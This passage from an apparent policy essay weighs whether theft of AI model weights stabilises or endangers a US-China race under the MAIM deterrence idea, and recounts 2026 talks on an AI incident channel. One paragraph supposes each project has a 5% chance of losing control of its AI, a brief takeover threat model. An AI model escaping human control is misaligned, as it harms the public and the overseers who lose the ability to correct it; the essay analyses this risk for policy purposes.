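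In the earlier example of automated research, after half a year a laggard was 15 months behind if it did not steal and nine months behind if it did. A government might tolerate a nine-month gap but start a war over a longer one. Delaney argues that if the laggard can keep stealing models deep into a period of rapid progress, no country may ever gain a large lead, so nobody would need to attack. The main reason to doubt this, which he also gives, is that China may not have enough chips to keep up even with the same models.

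A state that can no longer steal AI models may turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, a threat that stopped theft could make an attack on American data centers more likely.

Better security would have the same effect. Delaney advises people who favor MAIM not to seek SL5, RAND's highest security level. Weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing and sabotage it with a cyberattack, so they have less need for missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider security that could keep out a superpower implausible anyway. But the weaknesses that let a rival inspect or disrupt a project would often let it copy the weights too, so Delaney's advice is unwelcome to a government whose first concern is theft.

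Mazarr's plan avoids this conflict, since hardening AI infrastructure would improve resilience and could also help protect the weights. But it relies on promises of restraint to calm a rival that can neither steal nor attack.

Theft could also make the world more dangerous by putting a second copy of a powerful model in the hands of people who did not build it and may not know its faults. If each project had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, a second project would raise the total risk to almost 10%. The chances would not be fully independent, because both copies would share the same flaws, but the two countries would also be racing each other, which would leave them less time to find those flaws.

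The leader would probably not accept theft as a stabilizing measure either. In *AI 2027*, the American government responds to the theft with cyberattacks. Under MAIM, states would tolerate spying on their AI projects so that each can monitor the other, but Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that there is "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. An American company that found a Chinese agent on its network might not be able to tell which the agent intended.

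Theft is therefore most likely to be stabilizing while both countries expect it to keep them roughly level and the victim regards it as ordinary espionage. Those conditions are closer to the situation in late 2026 than to the one MAIM was designed for. If fully automated AI research began, the same theft could let a rival start its own recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors thought a state would go to great lengths to stop.

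### What the two governments have done

No government appears to have announced that it would answer the theft of an AI model with sabotage or force. The American threats of 2026 concerned distillation and went no further than sanctions. Washington may have secret plans, but they cannot deter a government that does not know about them.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day but used the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the dialogue's name does not mean that the talks are about the kind of system that motivates MAIM.

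ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the leaders ended their summit without a formal AI agreement, and American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*). The leaders did not seem equally worried about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

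The channel could still be useful if either country turned to sabotage. When a large training run fails, its owner may not know whether a software fault, a criminal or a rival state caused it, and a quick call might prevent retaliation for an accident. A victim of theft could also use the line to warn the other side privately. But the announcement mentioned neither theft nor sabotage, and each side would have to believe what the other told it. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking also created a hotline, and China later broke the pledge it made in that agreement.

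Both governments had promised another exchange by November, and Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. MAIM would require the two governments to go much further by telling each other which AI projects they would attack and letting inspectors into their data centers.
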